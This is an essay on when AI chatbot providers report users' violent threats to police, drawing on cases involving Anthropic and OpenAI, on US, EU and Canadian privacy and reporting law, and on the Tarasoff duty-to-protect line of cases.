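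An Anthropic spokesperson said this was "our safeguards process working as intended". That is a strange description of a delay of nearly four days. The company should have called on Friday if it thought a man with a new rifle was about to attack its staff. If it thought the danger was remote enough for the call to wait until after the weekend, it is less clear that it should have called at all. But software might have flagged the message on Friday and a reviewer might have opened it only on Tuesday morning, in which case the staff acted quickly and the queue was too slow. Anthropic could clear this up by publishing how long it usually takes for a person to read a flagged message, and how long after that it calls the police.

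According to the police report, Anthropic told officers that the man intended to kill the company's employees. The rest of the conversation may have supported this. But "intended" describes his state of mind, and an officer who reads only the report can't tell whether he stated that intent or the reviewer inferred it.

The man in South Korea also threatened Anthropic, telling Claude on November 24 that he would blow up the company's headquarters and send explosives by courier. At about 11 a.m. on December 2, police went to his home in Namyangju, near Seoul, with a special unit on standby. They found no explosives. According to 环球时报, he said that the chatbot's answers had annoyed him and that he had made the threat as a joke, and the police decided there was no real danger and did not open a formal case. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026)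 reports that the local force confirmed to AFP that it had sent officers to look for explosives or "other hazardous materials".

Eight days passed between the message and the visit, including the American Thanksgiving holiday. 环球时报 reports that Anthropic passed the information on promptly, so most of the delay would have been with the police agencies. Eight days was enough time to mail a bomb, and a man who had only been angry would have calmed down long before the visit and probably found it absurd.

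A provider that is the target of a threat has the same right as anyone else to call the police, and good reason to be nervous. Brinsa notes that, days after the August messages, security guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said that an executive would be killed. But people who are angry with a chatbot are likely to vent by threatening the company that made it. If that company also decides which threats to report, it may take threats against its own staff more seriously than threats against other people. Two cases are far too few to show that Anthropic does this. It could guard against the risk by having someone outside the threatened office review threats against its staff, and by counting them separately when it publishes figures.

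Both men said they were joking. Some people who say this to the police are lying, so a provider can't simply believe them, but it can look for evidence before it reports them. Earlier messages may suggest that the user was venting, for example if they had spent an hour insulting Claude over a badly written spreadsheet formula. The chatbot could also ask, at the time, whether the user meant it. A denial wouldn't prove much, but a reply with a street plan of the area would be strong evidence that the user was serious.

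Police can often check claims that a reviewer can't. California keeps records of gun sales by licensed dealers, so officers in San Francisco could look for a recent rifle purchase before going to anyone's home. Florida law bars the authorities from keeping a registry of gun owners, so police there would find it harder to check without asking the person. A report is therefore more useful if it separates the user's factual claims, such as having bought a rifle on Thursday, from the reviewer's opinion of the user.

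### The woman who used Claude as a diary

At 5:10 a.m. on September 26, 2026, a woman of 30 from Bonita Springs, in Lee County, Florida, wrote to Claude that she was going to shoot up the county sheriff's office. TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026) takes the date from the arrest report, and Brinsa gives the time. About 20 hours later, she wrote that she had gotten a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and its human reviewers read them because they were so severe. The company judged the threat credible and told the police, according to Wilkins's *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026).

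Deputies arrested the woman at home. Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, reported the arrest on October 5. She faces a charge of making a written threat, a second-degree felony in Florida that carries up to 15 years in prison. The sheriff said she had told investigators that she used Claude like a diary.

Anthropic's decision seems reasonable. The woman had named a building where people worked, and within a day she claimed to have a new weapon. A reviewer could not know whether she was describing a fantasy, and if she had attacked the building that week, nobody would have excused the company for thinking she was writing a diary.

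The felony charge is harder to defend. The Florida statute covers written threats that a person sends, posts or transmits in a way that lets somebody else view them. A message to Claude might qualify where a page in a paper diary normally wouldn't, because Anthropic's staff can read flagged chats. But the US Supreme Court held in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that, to punish someone for a threat, the state must show at least that they consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see their words as threatening violence. The woman apparently didn't expect anyone to read her messages, and it is hard to see how she could have disregarded that risk if so. Prosecutors could argue that she ought to have known, because Anthropic discloses that it may review conversations. The case does not appear to have been resolved by early December.

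The provider's report warned the police about a possible attack, but it also gave them the words that may themselves be the crime. A company that only wants officers to check on someone can't control what a prosecutor does afterwards. The police in Namyangju left without opening a case, while somewhat similar words in Bonita Springs led to a felony charge. The Bonita Springs words were more alarming, though, because they included a claim about a new gun. A provider that can choose between the local sheriff and, say, a county mental health crisis team should consider the risk of prosecution, particularly when the sheriff's own office is the target.

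People have always written things in private that they would never say or do. They used to write them on paper or in a file that nobody scanned. Claude replies, which encourages them to go on, and it feels more like a confidant than a company's server. Providers benefit from that impression, so it seems fair to expect them to correct it. A line in a privacy policy is not enough, but Claude could tell a user who starts to write about hurting someone that staff may read the conversation and that the company can contact the police. This might stop some people from writing, and a few of them might be dangerous people whom reviewers would otherwise have noticed. But it would give everyone else a chance to explain what they meant or write elsewhere.

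These are only the cases that became public, and others may have gone better or worse. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) links to a Tom's Hardware article reporting that at least three Claude conversations reached the police between August and early October. Reporters are drawn to arrests and odd stories, and probably wouldn't cover a referral that the police ignored or that led only to a quiet conversation on a doorstep.

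### What a provider owes a user it has reported

After a referral, the provider and the user have partly opposed interests. The provider still holds most of the evidence, though it may think its part is over. It may be the only party that can clear an innocent user, and a court trying a guilty one will need a reliable record.

The provider first owes the user a complete record. It should give the police the flagged lines, the chatbot's replies, the times of the messages and enough of the surrounding conversation to show whether it was a story, an argument or a plan. Such records increasingly appear in court. The Washington Post counted at least 12 American criminal or civil cases over two years in which chatbot conversations served as evidence, according to 环球时报.

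Sending more text also exposes more of the user's private life. The farmer's account might have contained two months of questions about his health, his marriage and his debts, most of them irrelevant to the police. A sensible compromise would be to send the whole flagged conversation, along with any other passages that make the threat seem more or less serious. The provider would keep the rest, unaltered, in case a court or the user's lawyer needed it.

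It would have to do this on the day of the referral. OpenAI and Anthropic normally erase deleted chats within 30 days, and the farmer was in detention for 54. A frightened relative who deleted the account could destroy the evidence that would have cleared him. Flagged chats may last longer, but a user's defense might depend on one that nobody flagged, such as a chat from the week before asking for help with the plot of a crime novel. The lawyer also needs a way to get the records, because a man in a Brazilian cell can't log in to export his data, as Anthropic allows banned users to do.

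The provider should also state in the report what it doesn't know. It might say that it has not confirmed who was using the account, that the translation came from software, or that the reviewer read three conversations out of 90. This takes a few minutes to write and could change how officers approach the house.

Providers also need to correct their mistakes. Suppose a reviewer reports a user on Monday and on Tuesday finds an earlier chat in which the same threat appears as dialogue in a film script. The provider should tell the police at once. In the South Korean case, a correction sent by the same route as the report would have gone through the FBI and the national police before reaching Namyangju, and it might have arrived after the officers did. Each referral should therefore include a reference number and a named company contact whom the local police can phone at any hour. The local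 officers would also need to send their own contact details back along the same route.

Users should be able to appeal a referral as well as a ban. An appeal can't undo a visit from the police, but it could lead the company to send a correction, remove a false label from the account, and tell any other agency that received the report. A successful appeal wouldn't always mean getting the account back. A man who jokes about shooting a chief executive has probably broken the provider's rules even if he owns no gun, and the company may reasonably not want him as a customer. But it shouldn't keep treating him as a would-be killer after the police have decided he isn't one. Google made much the same mistake with Mark, the father who had photographed his son for a nurse.

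To make such corrections, the provider has to find out what happened after each referral. It could ask the police for the outcome a month later and again when any court case ends. Some forces will refuse or never reply, and a provider shouldn't press for details of an open investigation, but even partial answers would be useful. If officers keep finding that people who threaten the company after a bad answer are harmless, reviewers can look harder at those cases before contacting the police. Unless OpenAI collects this information, it can't know whether its referrals are disrupting violent plots, and two news stories are too small a sample to tell.

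Follow-up also matters for the user's own safety. The analyst and the farmer had both written about killing themselves as well as someone else. An arrest may protect the other person but leave the user more desperate, with no job and a criminal case. The provider can't treat the user, but it can make sure the police receive the warning about suicide along with the warning about murder, so that someone at the jail knows to watch the user.

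## What statutes forbid, permit and require

No statute seems to have forced OpenAI or Anthropic to make any of the police reports described above. American law generally forbids companies that carry or store people's messages from disclosing them, with exceptions. European and Canadian privacy laws work in a broadly similar way. Duties to report are rarer, and the firmest ones concern child sexual abuse.

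| Law | Forbids | Permits | Requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: Stored Communications Act | Disclosing what users wrote | Telling American authorities in an emergency | No reports |
| US: section 2258A | Nothing relevant here | Reporting planned child exploitation | Reporting apparent child sexual abuse material |
| EU: Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Nothing relevant here | Nothing relevant here | Reporting suspected crimes that threaten life or safety |
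| EU: GDPR | Disclosing personal data without a legal ground | Disclosure to protect someone's life | No reports to police |
| Canada: federal privacy law | Disclosing personal data without consent | Disclosure in an emergency | Written notice to the user afterwards |
| Canada: Bill C-34 (not yet law) | Nothing relevant here | Nothing relevant here | Crisis measures during chats, and figures on police reports |

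### The American ban and its emergency exception

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers two kinds of company. Electronic communication services, such as email providers, let people send and receive messages. Remote computing services, such as cloud storage companies, store or process data for the public. According to the Congressional Research Service (2022), Section 2702 of the federal criminal code forbids both from knowingly disclosing stored communications to any person or entity. The ban covers any information about the substance of a message, so a provider can't avoid it by paraphrasing. The section also restricts what providers can tell the government about a customer's identity.

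The emergency exception allows disclosure to a "governmental entity". The provider must believe in good faith that someone could die or be seriously hurt and that the emergency leaves no time to wait, according to the text on FindLaw. A good-faith belief qualifies even if it turns out to be wrong. The danger can be to "any person", including the user, so the Act would let a provider call for help during a suicide attempt.

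The danger also doesn't have to be immediate. The first version of the exception, from 2001, included the word "immediate", but Congress removed it the following year. OpenAI's "imminent and credible" threshold is therefore stricter than the Act. A threat with no date is still harder to fit under the exception, because the provider has to believe that the emergency can't wait. But some OpenAI employees reportedly saw an imminent risk in Van Rootselaar's conversations in June 2025, and if the company had agreed, the Act would probably have protected a report. OpenAI has attributed its decision not to report to its own threshold, not to the Act.

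The exception is narrower about who can receive the information. It does not let a provider tell a woman what her former boyfriend has written about killing her, or tell Jonathan Gavalas's father what his son was saying to Gemini. The provider would need another ground, such as the user's consent. A user who names a trusted contact has given fairly clear consent. A provider could argue that all users consent by accepting its terms of service, but a general clause about safety is much weaker evidence of consent than naming a specific person.

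The exception also doesn't cover disclosures to foreign police. An older text of it, hosted by Fresno State, refers to a "Federal, State, or local governmental entity". Congress later shortened the phrase but defined "governmental entity" to include only American ones. This may be why the Brazilian and South Korean reports went through the FBI.

Two other exceptions matter less. A provider may disclose messages where necessary to protect its own rights or property, which could cover the threats against Anthropic's headquarters. The U.S. Code (2010) also allows it to give police inadvertently obtained evidence of a crime, but a company that runs classifiers to look for violence would struggle to argue that it found such evidence inadvertently.

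### Whether the Act covers chatbots

All this assumes that the Act applies to chatbots, which Congress did not have in mind in 1986. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Riana Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that it does. Courts have long treated data sent between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications, even though only a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search queries as the contents of communications. She sees no reason to treat prompts differently, and thinks the chatbot's replies are protected too.

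Pfefferkorn also points to a federal search warrant for ChatGPT data, in which an agent from Homeland Security Investigations cited the Act. The citation is some evidence that the government thinks the Act applies, but she concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a standard form for email. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that lawyers on a panel also thought many chatbots were likely to fall under both of the Act's definitions.

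There are two good arguments on the other side. One is that a chatbot company takes part in the conversation rather than carrying it for someone else. In a 2005 case about the airline JetBlue, a federal court held that a company does not become a communication service just by dealing with its customers through a website. ChatGPT is closer to a communication service, since conversation is the product, but people don't use it mainly to send messages to each other.

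The other argument depends on how the company uses the text. The Act protects data held by a remote computing service only if the company can't access it for anything but storage or processing. OpenAI uses many people's chats to improve its models. In 2024, a California appeals court held that the Act did not protect content on Snapchat and Meta's services because Snap and Meta also used it for their own business. The state's supreme court agreed to review the decision. According to a critique of the ruling in Lawfare, Congress tried in 1986 to define providers broadly enough to cover future technology.

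The dispute makes little difference when a threat is urgent, because the Act allows a report to American police that meets its exception, and the provider doesn't need the exception if the Act doesn't apply. The dispute matters more when the danger isn't urgent or the provider wants to warn a private person. It also affects lawsuits. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* argues that the Act probably prevents people from using civil subpoenas to get chats from the provider. If so, a victim's family might have to get them from the user.

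### A duty to report child sexual abuse, but not to look for it

Section 2258A requires a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible. In 2024 Congress extended the duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors. It also required providers to preserve what they report for a year, up from 90 days. A large provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that. The Stored Communications Act exempts reports to NCMEC from its disclosure ban.

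The law lets providers decide much of what a report contains, which helps explain why the officers whom Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues interviewed found so many reports hard to use. The law also applies only to the two kinds of company that the Stored Communications Act covers. A chatbot company that denied being either could avoid the ban on disclosure, but it would then have to explain why it reports to NCMEC. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in six months, which suggests that it thinks the duty to report applies to it, although a company can also report voluntarily.

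Section 2258A explicitly does not require providers to monitor users or search for abuse material, although a company that never looks will have little to report. Congress had a constitutional reason not to require searches. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but generally not by private companies. If a statute forced a company to search everyone's messages, a court could treat the company as the government's agent, and the searches would then probably need warrants. Defendants could ask courts to exclude evidence found without one, and some abusers might avoid conviction as a result.

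The Supreme Court applied this reasoning to railroads in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules required railroads to test crews for drugs after serious accidents and authorized them to test in other cases. The court held that the Fourth Amendment applied even to the optional tests, because the government had done so much to encourage them. It then upheld the tests as reasonable, but searching a billion people's private conversations would be harder to defend.

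In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software found that one of four images attached to an email matched a known abuse image. AOL sent the email unopened to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and all four attachments. A federal appeals court, in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, held that NCMEC was a governmental entity or at least the government's agent, and that the analyst had carried out a search. The court did not treat AOL as an agent. It later let the evidence stand because the analyst had acted in good faith. In *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), another appeals court had held that a provider that chooses to scan does not become a government agent just because it has a duty to report.

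These cases also affect what a provider should send to the police. Officers can generally look at what a private party has already examined, but they may need a warrant to go further. If a reviewer has read one conversation and the provider sends 90, an officer who reads the other 89 may be conducting a new search, which would require a warrant unless the emergency justifies acting without one. The provider should therefore make clear which messages a person has read.

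### Requiring reports of threats in the United States

No American statute appears to require a chatbot company to tell the police about a threat of violence, and it is unclear whether any bill to require this was close to passing by early December 2026. California and New York have laws on companion chatbots that require operators to refer suicidal users to crisis services, but these laws don't require them to call the police.

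Congress could copy section 2258A and require providers to report serious threats they find, without requiring them to search for them. States have less freedom because they can't override the federal ban on disclosure. If that ban covers chatbots, a state could safely require a report only where a federal exception already allows it, which in practice mostly means emergencies.

Either kind of law would give companies an incentive to employ fewer reviewers, because they would have to report what they find but wouldn't have to look for it. That risk already exists with abuse images, but software can recognize a known image without anyone reading a conversation. Recognizing a serious threat usually takes a human reviewer, whom a provider could decide not to hire.

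### Europe's wider duty

Article 18 of the Digital Services Act goes further than anything in American law. It requires hosting services of any size to promptly inform the authorities if they become aware of information that raises a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. They must also pass on all the relevant information they have. A service that can't tell which member state is concerned can inform Europol, the EU's police agency, or the authorities where it is established.

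This threshold is lower than OpenAI's because it requires a suspicion, not a credible risk, and a crime can be likely without being imminent. If Van Rootselaar had lived in France, a reviewer who suspected that she would carry out a shooting might have had to report her even without knowing of a planned date. But the article doesn't cover people who are a danger only to themselves, because suicide isn't a crime.

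Article 18 applies to chatbots only if they count as hosting services, which is unsettled. The same question affects European users' right to a statement of reasons when a provider bans them. A provider that wants to be safe should assume that Article 18 applies once a reviewer has read a threat. It is less clear that a company "becomes aware" of a threat when only a classifier has flagged it. The Act also rules out any general duty to monitor, so Europe has the same incentive problem as the United States.

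Under the GDPR, a provider needs a legal ground to share a user's data. The duty to report under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act is one such ground. When that duty doesn't apply, Article 6 of the GDPR still permits disclosure necessary to protect the "vital interests" of the user or someone else, which in practice means their life or physical safety. Providers may also have a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes.

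What suicidal users write will often count as health data, which Article 9 protects more strictly. The provider can then rely on the vital interests ground only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, such as someone who has taken an overdose and stopped replying. A conscious adult who tells ChatGPT not to call anyone is probably still capable of consenting, so the provider would need another ground, perhaps in national law.

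### The emergency rule in Canadian privacy law

Canada's federal private-sector privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), usually requires a company to get consent before disclosing personal information. But a company may disclose it without consent to a person who needs it because of an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. That person need not be a police officer, so PIPEDA itself would let a provider warn the target of a threat or call a suicidal user's brother.

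If the user is alive, the company must tell them in writing, without delay, that it has made the disclosure. None of the seven companies covered in the previous section promises this. The rule seems fair for a suicidal user, who will probably find out anyway. It is riskier when the user is planning an attack and the police haven't yet reached them.

A provider can avoid that risk by relying on another part of PIPEDA. It may tell a government institution, on its own initiative, about information that it reasonably believes relates to a crime that someone has committed or is about to commit. This ground does not carry the same duty to notify the user. A provider worried about tipping off an attacker would presumably choose it, so the user may learn about the report only if the provider relies on the emergency ground instead. Neither ground requires the provider to report anything.

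### What Bill C-34 would change

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge attack. It is not yet law. By December 5, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The governing Liberals have a majority, so they can decide which amendments pass. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, mentioned Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before the committee.

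Canada's *Bill C-34* (House of Commons, 2026) would regulate chatbots that can simulate a lasting human relationship and have more users than a threshold the government would set later. The government could also add a smaller chatbot that poses a significant risk. Under section 51, if a user expressed suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and then direct the user to a suitable crisis service that was open and staffed by people.

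Requiring that a human answer is an improvement on a phone number that may go unanswered at 3 a.m. But section 51 applies only while the user is still chatting, so it would not cover a danger that a reviewer discovers two days later. It could also interrupt people too readily, because "suicidal ideation" includes passing thoughts that many people have without any plan to act. Some of them may stop mentioning these thoughts if the chatbot breaks off every time. The bill does not make clear how soon the conversation can resume.

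The bill doesn't require chatbot companies to notify the police, but it does require them to submit a digital safety plan to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. The plan must describe the company's criteria and procedures, "if any", for deciding when to notify the RCMP or another police force that a user may kill or seriously injure someone else. It must also give the number of notifications, the forces that received them, and the circumstances of each. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by reporting that it has none.

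Even so, this could be useful, because the commission could see OpenAI's unpublished criteria and judge whether they make sense. The bill also covers more cases than OpenAI's "imminent" ones, because it refers to reasonable grounds to suspect a risk. It would not count reports about users who endanger only themselves.

A company that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to 3% of its global revenue or $10 million, whichever is greater, and larger fines for some offences, according to Fasken's *Government of Canada Introduces the Safe Social Media Act* (2026). Section 52 would let the government use regulations to impose further measures for users in crisis. Ministers might try to use that power to require companies to call the police, though opponents could argue that such a serious duty belongs in the statute.

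### British Columbia wants more, and Geist wanted less

Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, welcomed the bill but complained that it doesn't require AI companies to report violent content to the police. The province had asked for such a requirement after Tumbler Ridge. Miller told her that the government wanted guidelines on companies' responsibility to report, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Guidelines would be easier to revise than a statute, but companies might also ignore them more easily.

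In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, thinks the police should investigate a real concern about people's safety even if the threat isn't imminent. But she warns that a duty to report every suspicion would overwhelm them and cover harmless behavior. She also expects a legal minimum to end up close to the policy OpenAI already had. If she is right, a case like Van Rootselaar's could still go unreported even if the province gets the reporting duty it wants.

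Under a wider duty to report, companies would send the police anything doubtful if the law punished them for failing to report but not for reporting too much. In 2021 the federal government floated a duty to report online harms to the police and dropped it after strong opposition.

The law professor Michael Geist objected to the whole approach before C-34 appeared, in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*. He was responding to proposals to revive an earlier bill, C-63, and extend it to chatbots. That bill covered content that spreads to a large audience, excluded private messages and did not require companies to search for harmful content. Geist compared a ChatGPT conversation to a private message, an email or a search query because it has no audience. Companies would have to analyze private exchanges to find dangerous users, which C-63's safeguards were meant to prevent.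 He preferred a separate law that would make companies disclose their safety policies and show how they enforce them.

C-34 follows some of this advice. It calls for disclosure of reporting criteria, and section 12 preserves the rule that companies needn't proactively search for harmful content. But its exemption for private messaging covers social media and other online services and doesn't mention chatbots. Section 51 also seems to require proactive searching despite section 12, because a chatbot can't interrupt every user who expresses suicidal thoughts unless software checks every message. The government could answer that a user's cry for help isn't "harmful content", and that the chatbot has to process the message anyway to reply. That answer is fair if the check happens during the chat and leaves no record, but weaker if the company keeps the result and a reviewer reads it later.

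Geist has also criticized how much the bill leaves undecided. He objected that the commission would have to draw the line between companion chatbots and productivity tools, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots*. His opening remarks to the committee, in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), focused on the ban on social media accounts for under-16s, the matters left to regulation, and online hate. The ban and the definition of hate have dominated the debate, so a duty to report threats may get little attention when the committee considers amendments.

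### A threat written in Kelowna

Suppose a man in Kelowna, British Columbia, tells ChatGPT on Monday that he will drive to his former business partner's house on Friday and shoot him. He gives the address. A reviewer in California reads the conversation on Wednesday.

If the Stored Communications Act applies, OpenAI needs an exception before it can disclose what the user wrote. The emergency exception fits, since there is a target, a method and two days left. But it covers disclosure only to American authorities, so the safest course is to call the FBI and ask it to contact the RCMP.

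OpenAI could also try to call the RCMP directly, as its promise of a direct line to Canadian police implies it would. It might argue that the man consented by accepting its terms, or that it was the intended recipient of his message and the Act lets a recipient consent to disclosure. No court appears to have decided whether this works for a chatbot. The restriction on account records is looser because it applies only to disclosures to American authorities, so OpenAI could give the RCMP the man's name and email address and tell officers to call the FBI at once, without revealing what he wrote.

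PIPEDA would probably apply too, because OpenAI serves Canadians, and it permits the disclosure. If OpenAI relies on the emergency ground, it has to notify the man in writing without delay, perhaps before the police reach him. OpenAI would do better to rely on the ground for crimes about to happen, although a report to the FBI may not count as a disclosure to a "government institution" under Canadian law.

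OpenAI might also want to phone the business partner, who could leave town by Thursday. PIPEDA's emergency ground would allow the call, but the American exception wouldn't, so OpenAI would have to rely on the man's supposed consent or leave the warning to the police.

No statute in either country would require OpenAI to do any of this. Section 2258A covers only child exploitation, and Bill C-34 isn't in force. If it were, ChatGPT would have had to interrupt the man on Monday and direct him to a crisis service, but the bill would still not have required the reviewer to call anyone on Wednesday. If the same man had written from Lyon about a partner who lived there, and if ChatGPT counts as a hosting service, Article 18 would have required OpenAI to tell the French authorities promptly. In Kelowna, any legal duty to act would have to come from negligence law.

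## The therapist's duty to protect, and whether it extends to AI providers

Under negligence law, people generally have no duty to act on a danger they didn't create. A bus passenger who overhears a stranger planning a murder, for example, doesn't have to call the police. In much of the United States, therapists are an exception because of a case that began with a killing in Berkeley, California, in 1969. No court appears to have decided whether AI providers are an exception too, but the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting may produce the first ruling.

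### The killing of Tatiana Tarasoff

Prosenjit Poddar was an outpatient at a University of California hospital. In August 1969 he told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should be held in a mental hospital for observation, and Moore wrote to the campus police for help. Officers detained Poddar, thought he seemed rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return Moore's letter, ordered the copies and Moore's notes destroyed, and ruled out any further attempt to confine Poddar. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and Poddar killed her on October 27.

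This is her parents' version. The trial court had dismissed their suit, so the appeal was about whether they would have a case if everything they alleged was true.

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court allowed the claim against the therapists to go ahead. Justice Mathew Tobriner accepted the general rule that nobody has to control another person's conduct or warn the people it endangers. But courts made an exception if the defendant had a "special relationship" with the dangerous person or the potential victim. They had already held doctors liable to people who caught a contagious disease from a patient after the doctor carelessly failed to diagnose it. Tobriner thought a therapist's relationship with a patient could likewise create a duty to protect others. A therapist who concludes, or by the standards of the profession should conclude,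 that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must therefore take reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim.

The court had first decided the case in 1974, in an opinion also titled *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which required only a warning. After rehearing the case, the court replaced this with a duty to protect, which a therapist might meet by warning the victim, calling the police, or taking some other step, depending on the facts. Calling the police wasn't necessarily enough. Moore had done that, but Poddar was free again and Tarasoff still didn't know she was in danger.

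In its 1974 opinion, the court also based the duty on a second reason, that people who contribute to a danger have to warn those it threatens. Poddar broke off therapy after the police released him, so the failed detention might have driven him away from treatment that could have changed his mind. In 1976 the court relied only on the special relationship and rejected the claim against the police. The abandoned reasoning still seems to fit a provider that bans a user it considers dangerous and then can no longer monitor them.

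Justice Stanley Mosk agreed with the result in 1976 only because the therapists had allegedly predicted the killing. He would not have made them liable for failing to predict one, which he said would lead into "the wonderland of clairvoyance". Justice William Clark dissented. He expected the duty to keep some potentially violent people out of therapy, make others hide their thoughts, and destroy the trust that makes treatment work. He also expected therapists afraid of lawsuits to issue too many warnings and confine harmless patients. He predicted that the duty would increase violence. Neither he nor the majority had good evidence about what patients would do. The majority considered the harm to patients speculative and called unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay for the lives of possible victims".

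### Whom the duty protects

Four years later, the California Supreme Court limited the duty to warn in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). The county had released a juvenile offender to his mother's home, knowing he had said he would kill a young child in the neighborhood. Within a day he killed a boy who lived a few doors away. The majority held that the county had no duty to warn anyone, because the threat was not aimed at any particular child. It feared that people would ignore warnings if they were issued for every such release, and it doubted that telling the police would help when the police had no duty to act.

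Tobriner dissented. He thought the county had a duty to act even if nobody could identify the victim, although that would affect what it had to do. The county could at least have told the mother, who might have kept her son away from small children. His view seems better, and it fits AI providers well because a provider that doesn't know whom a user might attack can still tell the police who the user is.

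California's legislature narrowed the duty further in 1985. Under section 43.92 of the Civil Code, people can sue a psychotherapist over a patient's violence only if the patient communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, according to Justia's *2022 California Code* (2022). A therapist who makes reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police is not liable. The legislature later renamed the duty to "warn and protect" a duty to "protect" and stated that the change was not substantive, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. California therapists must also tell the local police within 24 hours when a patient makes such a threat, according to CAMFT's *Your Duty to Report Serious Threats of Violence*, a guide from the state's association of marriage and family therapists. By comparison, Anthropic took nearly four days to report the user who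 threatened its chief executive.

Section 43.92 protects only psychotherapists. If a court extended *Tarasoff* to OpenAI, the company could face the broad 1976 rule, including liability for dangers it should have recognized, without the protection that therapists gained in 1985. A court could apply the statute's limits to OpenAI as well, but it would not have to.

The California Court of Appeal's *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004) widened the duty a little. Geno Colello, a former police officer, told his father he was thinking of harming his ex-girlfriend's new boyfriend, and the father told Colello's therapist, David Goldstein. Goldstein got Colello into a hospital, but a doctor discharged him the next day over Goldstein's objections. The day after that, Colello killed the boyfriend, Keith Ewing, and himself. Goldstein argued that he had no duty to warn Ewing because Colello had never made the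 threat to him directly. The court disagreed, holding that a threat can trigger the duty when a close relative passes it on to help the patient's treatment. By the same logic, if a worried sister emailed OpenAI about her brother's chats, the company would have trouble arguing that it only had to consider the chats.

Washington State extended the duty much further. Jan DeMeerleer, a psychiatrist's outpatient for nine years, had spoken of suicide and homicide but had never named his former fiancée or her children as targets. In 2010, three months after his last appointment, he killed her and her nine-year-old son, tried to kill another of her sons, and then killed himself. In *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), the Washington Supreme Court held that the psychiatrist owed a duty to any foreseeable victim, and left it to a jury to decide whether these victims were foreseeable. Stein notes in *Psychiatrists'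 Liability for Patient's Violence Against Other People* that the court also relaxed the requirement that a psychiatrist have control over the patient. Leaders of the American Psychiatric Association told Psychiatric News (2017) that it was unreasonable to hold clinicians liable to people their patients had never threatened. Even after *Volk*, the duty depends on a special relationship, as the law firm Smith Freed notes in its summary of a later case.

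Canada's best-known precedent concerns confidentiality. According to *Noticeboard* (1999), a man charged with aggravated sexual assault saw a psychiatrist at his lawyer's request and described detailed plans to kidnap and murder prostitutes. In *Jones v. Smith* (1999), usually known as *Smith v. Jones*, the Supreme Court of Canada held that even lawyer-client privilege must yield to an imminent risk of death or serious injury to an identifiable person or group. Judges weigh how clear, serious and imminent the danger is. The ruling did not establish that a professional who stays silent must compensate the victims.

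OpenAI's "imminent and credible" threshold looks a lot like this test. But the Canadian judges were deciding when to override one of the strongest protections the law gives any conversation. A chat with ChatGPT has no such protection, so it is hard to see why a warning based on it should require an equally urgent danger.

### Did the duty save lives?

American states still differ on whether therapists must warn or protect potential victims. According to Lior, 29 states require it, 17 permit it without requiring it, and four recognize no such duty. Ten of the states that recognize the duty base it on court decisions rather than statutes.

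The economist Griffin Edwards tested Clark's prediction in *Doing Their Duty* (2014), using the fact that states adopted their rules in different years and in different forms. His fixed-effects model controls for lasting differences between states, such as one always having more homicides than another, and estimates how homicides changed when a state's law did. *Doing Their Duty* concludes that mandatory duties increased homicides by about 5%. Edwards proposes an explanation close to Clark's, that some patients might avoid treatment that would have kept them from becoming violent.

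The finding deserves attention but is open to serious criticism. American homicide rates rose and fell sharply in the 1980s and 1990s, partly because of the crack trade, which reached different places at different times. If states with mandatory duties happened to be hit harder, the law's estimated effect could include deaths it did not cause. The effect is also surprisingly large. The United States has roughly 20,000 homicides in a typical year, so a 5% increase in every state would mean about 1,000 more. A law about therapists could have that effect only if therapy had been preventing a great many murders, and most killers are probably not in therapy.

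Therapists may not have followed the law very closely either. *Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect Statute* (1998) found that clinicians there rarely fulfilled the duty in the way the statute specified. This weakens the idea that warnings themselves drove patients away, although patients who believed that therapists reported people might still have kept quiet. The study also found that 51% of patients whose threats led to a notification had been arrested before, and 14% were arrested afterwards, so the police already knew about half of them, as the RCMP knew about Van Rootselaar.

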